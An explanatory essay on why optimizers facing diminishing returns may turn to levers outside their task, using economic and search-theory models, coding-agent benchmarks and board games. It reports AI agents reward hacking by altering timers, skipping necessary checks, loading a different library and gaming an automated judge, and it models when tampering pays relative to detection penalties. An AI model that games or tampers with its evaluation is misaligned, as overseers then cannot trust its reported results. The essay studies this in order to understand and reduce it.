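# Diminishing returns inside a task and the turn to levers outside it

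## What is inside a task and what is outside it

An optimizer is a process that searches for ways to raise a score. The training of a neural network is one example, and a software agent that repeatedly edits and tests a program is another. The score usually stands in for something people want, such as a faster program or a more helpful answer. AI safety researchers have long worried that an optimizer may raise the score in ways that the people who set the task did not intend. One argument about when this happens starts from the economic observation that easy improvements come first and later ones take more effort. As improvements get harder, the optimizer may keep making ever smaller improvements in the work itself, or it may turn to the computers, files, people and institutions that surround the work and also affect the score.

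### An agent told to make a program faster

Suppose a company gives an AI agent a slow program and asks it to reduce the program's measured running time. The agent can do this by writing a better algorithm, but also by obtaining a faster computer or interfering with the timer.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for AI agents, contains 102 real tasks of this kind, drawn from the revision histories of 10 codebases. The agent receives a codebase and a performance test, and the benchmark compares its speed-up with an expert developer's. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, the agents can run code, create and change files, browse the web and use a terminal. They can therefore reach much more than the few functions that need speeding up.

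The *domain* of a task is the set of variables and actions that whoever set the task meant it to cover. Here the domain is the program's source code and the edits an agent can make to it. Because the boundary depends on someone's intentions, it can be vague. Many programmers would count changing the compiler settings as part of the task, but others might not.

A *coupling* is a causal link between something outside the domain and the score. For example, many things outside the domain can affect running time, including the speed of the processor, other programs that compete for it, the temperature of the machine, the system clock and the script that reads the clock. An *outside lever* is a coupling that the optimizer can predict and act on well enough to raise its score. In a *closed domain*, no available action reaches anything outside the domain that affects the score. In an *open task environment*,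 such as the one where the agent with a terminal works, some available actions do.

An *in-domain gain* is a score improvement from doing the task better with the actions that belong to it. If the program sorts 10,000 records by comparing every record with every other, it makes about 50 million comparisons. A standard method such as merge sort needs fewer than 135,000. Further improvements to the sorting can then add little, because no method that works by comparing records can guarantee fewer than about 118,000.

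The *marginal return* of a route is the extra score gained from one more unit of effort on it. Suppose the program takes 100 seconds to run. A day's work on the algorithm cuts this to 20 seconds, a second day on the layout of data in memory cuts it to 14, and a third day of small repairs cuts it to 12. The marginal return of in-domain work has fallen from 80 seconds a day to 6 and then to 2. A faster processor would halve whatever time remains and take a day to install. Installing it on the first day would save 50 seconds, less than the 80 saved by the new algorithm, but installing it on the second day would save 10, more than the 6 saved by the new memory layout. The *switch point* is the amount of effort at which an outside lever first returns more per unit than further in-domain work. In this example, it comes after one day.

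*Optimization pressure* is a measure of how hard an optimizer pushes on a score. For the agent it could be hours of work or the number of program versions it tries. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, lists sample counts, training resources, context length and permitted edits as possible budgets. Research on language models often uses a distance instead: how far the outputs of the tuned model have moved from those of the model it started from. The usual distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when both models give every output the same probability and grows as they come apart. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution, and proved that

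Δ ≤ σ√(2K),

where Δ is the average gain in true quality, σ is the spread of quality among responses and K is the KL budget. Doubling this ceiling takes four times the budget, and its slope, σ/√(2K), shrinks as K grows. Aouad and colleagues liken the whole process to picking the best from a series of random draws. The best of 10 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 about 2.5, and the best of 1,000 about 3.2. The last 900 draws add less than the 90 before them.

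Putting more pressure on a system is different from giving it more options. Wahi argues that giving a system access to files changes its environment, even if it takes only a line of text, and that experimenters should report it as a change in environment. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that holds the timer has a lever that an agent without those rights lacks, however long either works.

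### Why people can usually ignore the outside

Herbert Simon, an economist and early AI researcher, gave the classic account of why boundaries of this kind work in *The architecture of complexity* (1962). He called a system nearly decomposable if its parts interact strongly within themselves and only weakly with each other. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the temperatures start out uneven, after a few hours the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, while the rooms may still differ. After several days the whole building has nearly one temperature. In the short run, each room behaves almost independently of the others. In the long run, it depends only on their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict what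 happens next. For many purposes an observer can ignore the weak links, and Simon thought most things in the world are only weakly connected to most other things.

A programmer relies on this without thinking about it. The processor and the clock's rate stay the same during a week's work, so the difference between two timings reflects the difference between two versions of the code. But some of these links seem weak only because they seldom vary. If the clock ran at half speed, the measured time would halve at once. Simon's result describes heat that flows by itself, and it doesn't necessarily hold in a building where someone benefits from a higher reading on one thermometer and is free to open doors.

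The philosopher Paul Cilliers raised a different doubt in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. The links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict, and he thought it "a little optimistic" to assume that they matter little. This unpredictability makes the links risky for people to ignore, but also hard for an optimizer to exploit.

### Knowing about the outside and acting on it

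An agent that speeds up a program may use facts from far outside the program. For example, number theory can supply a faster way to multiply large integers, and a processor's manual gives the size of its cache, the small, fast memory that well-arranged code uses efficiently. The agent still only edits code, so the gain is in-domain.

Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, that a system can have broad knowledge and still have a narrow range of action. Machine translation, for example, requires knowledge of sports, technical subjects, human motives and much else to be done well, yet a translation system just takes in text and returns text. In a later retrospective, *Reframing superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler extended the point to language models, whose training and prompts help keep them on a task in a way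 that is "flawed, but bounded".

The translation example has a limit, because a translation affects whoever reads it. If the system's score came from readers' ratings, flattering readers might become a lever. Knowledge also affects what an agent can do with its access. For example, an agent that knows how the operating system keeps time is closer to being able to change the result.

### Couplings that no one can use

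Not every coupling is a lever, or every task in the physical world would be open to outside influence. *Almost all real-world domains are rich*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many pages on AI alignment, starts from the idea that most real things interact with many others, but it also mentions a pebble thrown on Earth. The pebble's gravity pulls on the moon, but an AI system presumably could not isolate any effect of that pull and control it. Similarly, the agent's typing warms the machine slightly, which in principle affects the next measurement of running time, but by far too little to be useful.

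Everitt, Carey and colleagues formalize part of this distinction in *Agent Incentives* (2021). They ask whether an agent would use its decision to control some variable X, which depends on whether controlling X would be useful and whether the decision can affect X. They draw decision problems as diagrams in which arrows stand for causal influence, and prove that a diagram allows an incentive to control X as a means to the score exactly when a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to the score. One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns its score from clicks. Controlling the opinions users held beforehand would be useful because those opinions affect what they click on, but no post can change what someone thought before reading it. The opinions users form afterwards lie on a path from the decision to the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to shift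 them. In the running-time case, a timer lies on such a path if the agent can write to the file that contains it, but not if it runs on a separate machine that the agent cannot influence.

An outside lever needs a causal path to the score, but a path alone is far from enough. If the score depended on the exact position of the moon, the pebble would lie on a path too. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot compare the strength of different incentives, because the diagrams contain no quantities. The optimizer must also know enough about the link to predict what an action will do, and the effect must be large enough to show up in the score. Whether the lever is worth the effort depends on what the same effort would achieve elsewhere, so the argument must consider marginal returns as well as causal paths.

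### Outside levers and reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means raising the measured score without achieving the result people wanted from the task. It overlaps with the use of outside levers, but neither contains the other.

If the company only wants its results sooner, it may welcome faster hardware, which is an outside lever. Buying that hardware achieves nothing if the company plans to sell the program to customers who have their own computers. Tampering with the timer is a hack in both cases, and METR's *Recent frontier models are reward hacking* (2025) documents agents doing it.

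Other hacks are confined to the program. Shetty and Jain (2025), in *Hungry, hungry reward hackers, and how we catch them*, report how agents behaved on the GSO tasks. One model had to check whether a list of row numbers was unbroken. Its code looked at only three of the numbers, which was fast but gave the wrong answer for some lists. Another model sped up the creation of certain data objects by deleting code that the program needed to save them later. The benchmark's tests missed both faults. A further patch did reach outside the program by making the test load a different copy of the software library, so the test no longer timed the code that the agent had to improve. In Wahi's text example, a revised prompt raised the pass rate that an automated judge gave to a system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's favoured vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying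 defects stayed the same.

| Route to a lower running time | Where it acts | Reward hacking? |
|---|---|---|
| Better algorithm | Inside the domain | No |
| Code that skips necessary checks | Inside the domain | Yes |
| Faster hardware that the company wants | Outside | No |
| Altered timer | Outside | Yes |

The code that skips checks does not fit a simple division of routes into in-domain gains and outside levers. It uses only actions that belong to the task, but it does not do the task better. Shetty and Jain had a language model judge each patch several times against written criteria, which they refined by checking hundreds of hacks by hand. On average, about 30% of the models' attempts counted as hacks. Hacks that also passed the correctness tests made up 18% of attempts, and those that met the benchmark's speed target as well made up between 1% and 5%. These are *hack rates*, the share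 of runs in which a system uses a shortcut that the experimenters count as reward hacking. They combine shortcuts inside the program with interference outside it, so they are not enough on their own to establish how often agents turn to outside levers.

### Running out of improvements and running out of score

*Saturation* is the state in which further in-domain effort brings little return. The score may still rise by other means. Suppose the agent has cut the program's running time to 11 seconds with the best known algorithm, and another day of work would save a few hundredths of a second. If the company rewards every second saved, the agent still has plenty to gain. A faster processor could halve the running time, and an altered timer could report almost any number.

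The incentives change if the company only checks whether the program meets a target. On GSO's main score, according to Shetty and Jain, a patch succeeds if the program remains correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed-up. Once a patch has passed, neither a better algorithm nor a tampered timer earns anything more, so the score gives the agent no further reason to look outside the task. But an agent stuck at 90% of the expert's speed-up may have almost nothing left to gain by honest work, while it could still get full credit for a pass by some other route.

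### The thesis

As an optimizer puts more effort into a task, its in-domain gains shrink, and couplings that were not worth acting on earlier can become the easiest way to raise the score further. If the score can still rise, and the optimizer can predict and act on one of those couplings, it will start to use that coupling under enough optimization pressure.

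## Why shrinking returns inside a task can make outside levers worth using

This conclusion depends on five premises:

1. Something outside the domain affects the score.
2. In-domain work has diminishing returns, so each unit of effort adds less than the one before.
3. The optimizer can find such a coupling and use it as an outside lever.
4. The costs of finding and using the lever, together with any penalty the optimizer can expect, do not cancel out what the lever returns.
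5. The optimizer keeps looking for a higher score after in-domain work has slowed down.

Couplings are easy to think of. Arbital's *real is rich* lists ways to win a real-world game of chess that have little to do with playing well, such as annoying the opponent, switching pieces while nobody is looking and bribing the referees. It also lists making badly designed circuits work as a radio to reach the internet and get help there. Very few people could build that radio, though even a child can annoy an opponent, so the list is better evidence that couplings exist than that a particular optimizer could use them.

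The Arbital entry *edge instantiation* argues that a target may not be enough to stop an optimizer, even if the score only records whether the target was met. Suppose an AI system scores 1 if a cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets and shutting down might succeed 99.9% of the time. Building helper machines that keep refilling the cauldron, in case something removes the water, might raise this to 99.99%. A system that maximizes its expected score prefers to build the helpers, even though the score can't go above 1. Similarly, an agent that isn't sure whether its faster program will pass a hidden test still has something to gain from tampering with the test.

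### Finding the switch point

Suppose an optimizer has B units of effort. It spends x units on in-domain work, which earn f(x) points, and y units on an outside lever, which earns a constant k points per unit. The score is

f(x) + k·y, with x + y = B.

The marginal return of the work is the slope f′(x), which falls as x grows. Moving a small amount of effort from the lever to the work gains f′(x) points per unit and loses k. While f′(x) is greater than k, the move is a net gain, so the best plan puts no effort into the lever. The slope eventually falls to k at the switch point, x*, where f′(x*) = k. Each unit of work beyond x* earns less than the lever does, so all further effort goes to the lever.

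For example, let f(x) = 100(1 − e^(−x/10)). The work can earn at most 100 points, and every 10 units of effort close about 63% of the remaining gap. The slope is 10e^(−x/10), so the first unit earns almost 10 points. If the lever earns k = 0.5 points per unit, the slope falls to k when e^(−x/10) = 0.05, which gives x* = 10 ln 20 ≈ 30. At that point the work has earned 95 of its 100 points.

| Effort available | Spent on the work | Spent on the lever | Score | Best score without the lever |
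|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| 30 | 30 | 0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 |
| 60 | 30 | 30 | 110.0 | 99.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 70 | 130.0 | 100.0 |

If the lever is tampering with a timer, the company gets 95 points' worth of real improvement however much effort the agent spends after the switch. The measured score keeps rising by half a point per unit of effort, while an honest agent's score would have flattened out. This assumes that the score has no upper limit. If it stopped at 100, the lever could add only the last 5 points, and the agent would have them all by the time it had spent 40 units.

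### The same rule in economics and engineering

In *Principles of Economics* (1890), the economist Alfred Marshall described a household that divides a year's yarn between socks and vests. If the last bundle would have done more good as socks than it did as vests, the household has made too many vests. The best division gives yarn the same marginal utility in every use. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) applies this equal-marginal-returns rule to an AI agent that spreads its effort over many aspects of quality. A use gets nothing, however, if even its first unit would be worth less than the last unit elsewhere. An outside lever therefore gets no effort until the switch point.

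The mathematician Bernard Koopman studied how the US Navy should search for objects at sea, such as submarines, and later treated the general problem of dividing limited effort between two related tasks in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort* (Koopman, 1953). *A Survey of Allocation Models in Search Theory* (Engler, 1970) sets out the search model. A searcher moves at random through a region. If the target is there, the probability of finding it is 1 − e^(−c), where c is the area swept divided by the area of the region. Returns diminish because the searcher increasingly crosses water already searched, and the curve has the same shape as f(x) above.

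Suppose a target is nine times as likely to be in the first of two equal-sized regions as in the second. The best plan is to search only the first region until a target there would have had a one-in-nine chance of escaping detection, and then to divide any further effort equally between the two.

Engineers know the same pattern as water-filling. In TU Berlin's *KKT Conditions and Water-Filling*, a transmitter has to divide its power among several channels, each with a noise floor n that is higher for worse channels. A channel that receives power p carries data at a rate of log₂(1 + p/n). The total rate is highest when each channel receives

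p = μ − n, or nothing if n is greater than μ,

where μ is the same for all channels and uses up the whole power budget. One can picture the channels as vessels whose bottoms stand at different heights. Pouring in the power like water fills them to a common level μ, and a vessel whose bottom is above that level stays dry.

With noise floors of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3.5 and a total power of 4, the water level is 2.5 and the channels receive 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. As the transmitter's total power rises from zero, it uses only the best channel at first. It adds the second when the total passes 0.5, the third when it passes 2.5 and the worst when it passes 7. The worst channel becomes worth using because the better channels have filled up enough that more power gains no more there than it would in the worst one, whose noise hasn't changed.

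An outside lever is like one of the poor channels, except that the lever in the worked example has constant returns, which makes it a basin of unlimited width. Once the water reaches it, the level stops rising and any further water flows into the basin. Most real levers probably have diminishing returns of their own. Suppose this one can yield at most 10 points, along the curve 10(1 − e^(−y/20)). Its first unit still earns about 0.5 points, so the switch point is still 30. After that, the optimizer puts two units of effort into the lever for every one it puts into the work. The company would then see both honest improvement and tampering from the same agent.

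### How much delay a weaker coupling buys

Weakening the links between a task and things outside it might help protect the task. If the timer is harder to influence, for instance, each unit of effort spent on influencing it yields less. How much this helps depends on the shape of the returns to effort inside the task.

In the example above, halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the switch point only from 30 to about 37. The slope of f(x) halves every 6.9 units, so after 6.9 more units, further work on the task returns as little as the weakened lever. Each further halving of k delays the switch by another 6.9 units.

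Suppose instead that f(x) = 10 ln(1 + x). The slope is 10/(1 + x), which again starts at 10 but falls much more slowly later on. The switch comes at x = 19 with k = 0.5 and at x = 39 with k = 0.25, so halving the strength of the lever now roughly doubles the amount of honest work.

| In-domain returns | Lever's return per unit | Switch point | Points from the work at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
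| 100(1 − e^(−x/10)) | 0.5 | 30 | 95.0 |
| 100(1 − e^(−x/10)) | 0.25 | 37 | 97.5 |
| 100(1 − e^(−x/10)) | 0.05 | 53 | 99.5 |
| 10 ln(1 + x) | 0.5 | 19 | 30.0 |
| 10 ln(1 + x) | 0.25 | 39 | 36.9 |
| 10 ln(1 + x) | 0.05 | 199 | 53.0 |

Weakening the lever tenfold adds 23 units of honest work in the first case and 180 in the second, because more useful work remains in the second. A task with a definite best solution may run out of improvements quickly, so even a weak lever soon becomes competitive. If a task can always be improved a little more, a weak lever may stay unattractive for a very long time. The ceiling that Aouad and colleagues derived for gains in response quality, σ√(2K), flattens even more slowly. If actual gains followed it, halving k would quadruple the KL budget at which the switch happens.

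No single one of these curves fits every task. De Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, considered the exponential curve fairly realistic for many military searches but unsuitable for some other problems, and extended Koopman's method to other shapes. Engler mentions prospecting for minerals and oil as cases where the exponential fails. A switch point exists whatever the exact curve, as long as the slope falls steadily from above k to below it, but any forecast of when the switch will come depends on the curve.

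### Relative price matters more than saturation

The condition f′(x) = k compares the marginal return on work with the return on the lever, and it includes no threshold at which the work counts as saturated. In the first example, the switch comes when the work has earned 95% of its possible points only because of the numbers chosen. If the lever earned 10 points per unit or more, the optimizer would use it from the start and do no work. Similarly, an agent that can read the answers in an unprotected file may have no reason to start on the problem.

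The same thing can happen because the work is hard. Suppose progress takes ten times as much effort as before, so f(x) = 100(1 − e^(−x/100)). The first unit of work now yields about 1 point, and the slope falls to 0.5 at x ≈ 69. The optimizer stops there, with 50 points of honest improvement still possible, because each further point would take too much effort. If k were 1, it would never start the honest work.

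Conversely, saturation may not lead to a switch. If the lever earns 0.0001 points per unit, it stays unused until x ≈ 115. By then the work can add only about another thousandth of a point, and most people would have considered it finished long before.

The lever can also start to earn more per unit of effort while the work stays the same. An optimizer with 33 units of effort ignores a lever that earns 0.25 points per unit, because the switch point is 37 units. If new access or greater skill raises that return to 0.5 points, the switch point falls to 30 and the optimizer begins to use the lever with the same budget. When an agent begins to tamper with its tests, it may have got better at tampering, so the change isn't proof that it had run out of honest improvements.

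The model also assumes that the lever's return does not shrink along with the return on the work, which isn't always true. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, study a student who can learn the material, cheat on a test or copy homework answers. Studying improves both the test and homework marks, while cheating improves only the first and copying only the second. Each mark has diminishing returns to the combined effort behind it, honest or not.

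Suppose a unit of study adds 2 to the total behind each of two marks, while a unit of cheating adds 3 to one total and a unit of copying adds 3 to the other. Replacing a unit of study then takes two thirds of a unit of each, or four thirds in all. Because this takes more effort than studying, the teacher can weight the two marks so that the student only studies, as Kleinberg and Raghavan prove. If cheating and copying added 5 each, two fifths of a unit of each would replace a unit of study with less effort, and no weighting could persuade the student to study at all. The amount of effort the student has and how quickly the marks level off affect which weights work, but not whether such weights exist.

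Diminishing returns lead an optimizer to switch from the work to the lever only if the return on the work falls faster than the return on the lever. In a simpler model, the score is f(x + b·y), where x is effort on the work, y is effort on the lever, and f is a curve that flattens. The marginal returns are f′ for the work and b·f′ for the lever. Both fall as the score rises, but their ratio is always b. The optimizer therefore uses the lever from the start if b is greater than 1 and never uses it if b is less than 1, however much effort it adds.

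The company's faster processor is an intermediate case. It halves the remaining running time, so it becomes less valuable as the program improves. But the return on improving the program further falls even faster, so the switch to the processor still happens. A timer that can be made to report any number keeps its full value however good the program is.

### The cost of effort and the cost of discovery

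So far the optimizer has had a fixed amount of effort and no other use for it. But effort may have a price, such as the cost of computing time. Kleinberg and Raghavan note that in their model a charge per unit of effort leads to the same behaviour as some fixed budget. Suppose the optimizer in the first example loses 1 point for each unit of effort. It stops after 23 units, having earned 90 points, because the next unit would earn less than 1 point. The lever earns only 0.5 points per unit, so it isn't worth using either. If the optimizer loses only 0.2 points per unit, it starts using the lever and has no reason to stop.

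An agent may also have to put effort into finding a lever before it earns anything from it, for example by exploring the file system, working out how the timer is started and testing whether changing it has any effect. Suppose this takes 12 units, after which the lever earns 0.5 points per unit as before. The optimizer now has to compare two complete plans. If it only does the work, it earns 100(1 − e^(−B/10)). If it also searches for the lever, it should still do about 30 units of work, which leaves B − 42 units for using the lever and earns roughly 95 + 0.5(B − 42) in total. The second plan is better once B exceeds about 50.7.

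Discovering the lever takes 12 units of effort, which delays the switch by almost 21. Just past 30 units, the lever is only slightly better than the work, so moving effort to it gains little. The gap must widen until the total gain makes up for the effort spent on discovery. For the same reason, even a discovery that takes a single unit moves the switch point noticeably, from 30 to about 34.8.

The change is also abrupt. An optimizer with slightly less than 50.7 units of effort spends them all on the work. With slightly more, it spends only 30 on the work, 12 on discovery and almost 9 on the lever. The points earned by honest work drop from 99.4 to 95, but the total score hardly changes because the lever makes up the difference. Someone who watched only the score would see nothing unusual at that moment. After that, the score would rise about eight times as fast with each extra unit of effort.

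In this comparison the optimizer plans the whole budget in advance, but without a discovery cost, planning ahead makes no difference. Engler describes a result of this kind by James Dobbie, who found that the best way to spend a total amount of effort on a search at sea is to spend part of it in the best way and then, if the search has not yet succeeded, spend the rest in the best way. An optimizer can therefore spend one unit at a time on whichever route is better and still reach the ideal division.

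This no longer holds when finding the lever takes work. The first 12 units of work on the search produce no return, so an optimizer that only compares the next unit on each route never starts looking. If it has already done 50 units of work and can't take them back, it must foresee about 13 more units before the search makes sense. A process without foresight could still find the lever by accident, without doing the 12 units of search.

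Prior knowledge matters for the same reason. With a budget between 30 and 50.7 units, the optimizer in the example uses the lever only if it already knows about it, so a remark in the documentation about how the timer works could change its behaviour. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), AI agents cheated less often when the file with the answers was harder to find.

### Where a penalty enters

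A penalty for using the lever can work like a discovery cost or like a weaker coupling, depending on whether the risk of detection grows with use. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) study this in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, using a model of people who can either improve or fake the information a decision depends on.

In their example, a rejected loan applicant can earn a credential at a cost of 0.6, exaggerate their income at a cost of 0.3 or misreport their assets at a cost of 0.2. Getting caught instead of accepted costs the applicant 2. If the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss is 0.1, so misreporting assets costs 0.3 in total and is still the cheapest option. If the lender detects 40%, the expected loss is 0.8 and the total rises to 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential instead. The switch happens at a detection rate of 20%, where both options cost 0.6.

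The probability of detection here depends on what the applicant fakes but not on how much, so the penalty affects whether the applicant fakes at all but not the size of the fake. In the score model, such a penalty is a fixed expected loss of points for using the lever at all. An expected loss of 6 points, for example from a 10% chance of losing 60, moves the switch to B ≈ 50.7. The 12 units of effort needed to discover the lever moved the switch to the same point, because they would have earned 6 points if spent on using the lever.

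If detection instead voids the whole score, an optimizer with more honest points loses more if it is caught. A 10% chance of detection moves the switch to about 61.7.

When heavier use makes detection more likely, the penalty also enters the comparison of marginal returns. If P(y) is the expected penalty after y units on the lever, the condition for dividing effort becomes

f′(x) = k − P′(y).

Suppose each unit on the lever raises the probability of detection by half a percentage point, and the penalty is 50 points. Each unit adds an expected penalty of 0.25 points, which reduces the lever's net return from 0.5 to 0.25. The switch point moves from 30 to about 37, as it would if the coupling were half as strong.

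A limited penalty can only delay the use of a lever whose returns have no limit. In the first example, once the optimizer has about 140 units to spend, using the lever is worthwhile even with a guaranteed loss of 50 points. But if tampering can add at most 6 points, an expected penalty of 6 points removes the incentive at any budget. Capping what a suspicious result can earn may therefore be more useful than continuing to raise the penalty.

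Only the product of a penalty's probability and severity affects the optimizer's choice, so a 1% chance of losing 600 points deters as much as a 10% chance of losing 60. But both numbers are the optimizer's own estimates. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti assume that the lender announces its checks in advance, but note that people respond to hidden checks according to how likely they think detection is. An applicant who thinks the chance is 2% will misreport assets even if the true rate is 40%. A neural network's training responds only to the scores it receives, so a penalty that comes after the score is final has no effect on that training.

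## Board games as closed domains, and what opens them

Board games show that an optimizer can become extremely strong without any action that affects things outside the game, and that a small change is enough to give it one.

### Why AlphaZero has no outside lever

AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes its design in enough detail to identify every way its decisions can affect its score.

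A game-playing program's only actions are moves. In chess, a neural network gives a probability to each of 4,672 moves, each defined by the square a piece starts on and how it travels from there. The program then sets the probability of every illegal move to zero and rescales the rest. It has no output for stopping the clock or talking to the opponent.

The rules score the final position as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The program practised in a simulator, playing 44 million games of chess in nine hours. Before each move it ran 800 simulations of how the game might continue, again using only the rules. The network's input is the last eight positions and a few facts that the rules require, such as which side may still castle, with nothing about the computer running the program or anyone watching.

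Hardware outside the game did affect how well AlphaZero played. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised chips to generate the practice games and 64 newer ones to train the network. With fewer chips, AlphaZero would have played fewer games in the same nine hours and would probably have ended up weaker. But AlphaZero could not obtain another chip by making a chess move. In the causal diagrams of Everitt and colleagues, an arrow would run from the chips to the score, but no arrow would run from the program's decisions to the chips.

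A closed domain can still have a badly chosen scoring rule. Silver and colleagues stopped practice chess games that ran too long and counted them as draws. A losing player could therefore get a draw by prolonging the game. This would exploit the scoring rule using only legal moves, just as some coding agents in GSO exploited weak tests without touching anything outside the program.

### Games with nothing left to gain

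When an optimizer in a closed domain runs out of improvements, its score stops rising. The clearest examples are solved games, where a proof establishes the result if neither side makes a mistake.

Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues proved in *Checkers is solved* (2007) that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw. They worked backwards from the end of the game, finding the result of every position with one piece, then two, and so on up to ten, which gave them a database of 39 trillion positions. A second search worked forwards from the opening until it reached positions in the database. The project began in 1989 and used an average of 50 computers in its last year. The program never loses, and more computing power would not improve its score against an opponent who also makes no mistakes.

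Othello has about 10²⁸ possible positions, far more than the 5 × 10²⁰ of checkers. Takizawa (2023) found in *Othello is Solved* that Othello, like checkers, is a draw with perfect play.

Even a solved game can leave room for improvement against people, because they make mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues note that their proof of a draw doesn't necessarily show how to win after the opponent blunders, since that information isn't needed to prove the draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) calls a game ultra-strongly solved if a known strategy also improves the chances of beating a fallible opponent. Many drawn positions in Nine Men's Morris are one small mistake away from a loss, so a program can gain by steering towards them.

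### What more computation buys in chess

Chess has no proof of this kind, though experts have long believed that perfect play leads to a draw. The results of the best programs fit that belief. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, a leading chess program, in 28 games out of 100 and drew the other 72.

*Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, can be used to measure how much extra thinking time is worth. In one set of tests, version 17 had 60 seconds per game plus 0.6 seconds per move, while the older version 14 had either the same time or several times as much. The programs played about 36,000 pairs of games at each setting, starting from a collection of short openings.

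| Time for version 14, compared with version 17 | Share of points won by version 14 | Pairs of games that ended level |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 39.9% | 62% |
| 4 times | 47.2% | 87% |
| 6 times | 48.3% | 90% |
| 8 times | 49.0% | 92% |

Version 14 gained about 7 percentage points from the first fourfold increase in time and less than 2 from a further doubling. With eight times as long to think, it had almost caught up with the newer program. To gain much more, it would have had to beat an opponent that it nearly always drew with.

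Extra time used to help more. In an older test from the same collection, one copy of Stockfish had eight times as long as another and won 78% of the points. By contrast, Rebel13's *Time odds matches* reports that Stockfish 14 scored only 53.4% with 16 seconds against a copy of itself with 8, and 89% of those games were draws.

The results of the Top Chess Engine Championship seem to show the opposite, but its organisers deliberately start games from risky, unbalanced openings to avoid draws, as The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) explains. Draws in Stockfish's title matches fell from 81 games out of 100 in 2018–19 to 36 in 2026, according to the list in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*. In the autumn 2020 match, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports, the scores were level as late as game 51, and Stockfish pulled away as the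 openings became more unbalanced.

In the Stockfish tests, with equal time, 62% of the game pairs between versions 17 and 14 ended level from ordinary openings, but only 15% did from a set of unbalanced ones. The newer version is much stronger, and ordinary openings hide most of the difference. A flat score can therefore mean that the test no longer measures improvement, even though the program is still improving. But the program can't choose an easier test for itself, because the organisers pick the openings.

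### Superhuman play can still have large gaps

Strong play in Go can still leave room for improvement. The program KataGo plays far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program to find ways to beat it. The attacker steers the game so that a large group of KataGo's stones forms a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo fails to detect the danger in time.

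More search did not remove the weakness. The attacker could beat KataGo even when KataGo used ten million steps of search on each move. One of the researchers, a skilled Go player, learned the method and used it to convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers then added positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a new attacker still won 65% of its games against the retrained program. After another round of training, another attacker won 56%, even though KataGo used 65,536 search steps per move. The researchers think the extra training made attacks harder and perhaps narrowed their range. But a human could easily play the positions correctly.

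All of these attacks used legal moves on an ordinary board, so the attackers' victories were in-domain gains. Effort aimed at finding KataGo's blind spots had a very high return, though someone who had measured only the return on more search might have concluded that KataGo had little left to gain. Saturation along one route doesn't prove that a domain has no improvements left. An optimizer may stop improving because it lacks a good search method, even though better solutions exist.

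### The game on paper and the game in the world

The rules of chess describe a mathematical object, but people play chess with bodies, clocks and computers, and these can matter once good moves stop separating the players. Correspondence chess is an example. Its players may take days or weeks over a move and use chess programs freely. According to the Correspondence Chess League of America, draws made up 26% of games in the first world championship final, which began in 1950, and 93% in the thirtieth, which ended in 2019.

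Jon Edwards won the 32nd championship with two wins and 14 draws. Edwards (2023) acknowledges in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one win came from an opponent's clerical error in entering a move. The other, according to The Spectator, came against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of his games. Without that player's games, the tournament's remaining 120 games produced a single ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game, which ended in a draw.

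The final of the 23rd World Cup, which the International Correspondence Chess Federation completed in July 2026, was similar. According to the federation's results page, the last-placed player drew six games and lost the other six by exceeding the time limit.

The lapses by Edwards's opponents were couplings between the game and the world outside it, and in such an even contest a typing mistake could affect the result more than months of analysis. Edwards didn't cause the lapses, so he wasn't using an outside lever, but a player who could predict or provoke them would have had a very valuable one.

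Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who wrote much of Arbital, distinguishes a game's logical version from its real-world version. He ranks domains by richness, from logical tic-tac-toe through logical chess, logical Go, real-world tic-tac-toe, the human brain and the internet to the real world. A domain is richer if its best strategies are harder for people to search through and if people can't easily rule out unexpected ways to reach a goal. Real-world tic-tac-toe ranks above logical Go, even though a child can learn to play it perfectly, because the physical game includes the players and their surroundings, which offer far more possibilities than any board.

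Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that every game and every computer is part of the real world. In its tic-tac-toe example, even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies, unless the player can use its circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and offer a bystander $20,000 to punch the person in the face.

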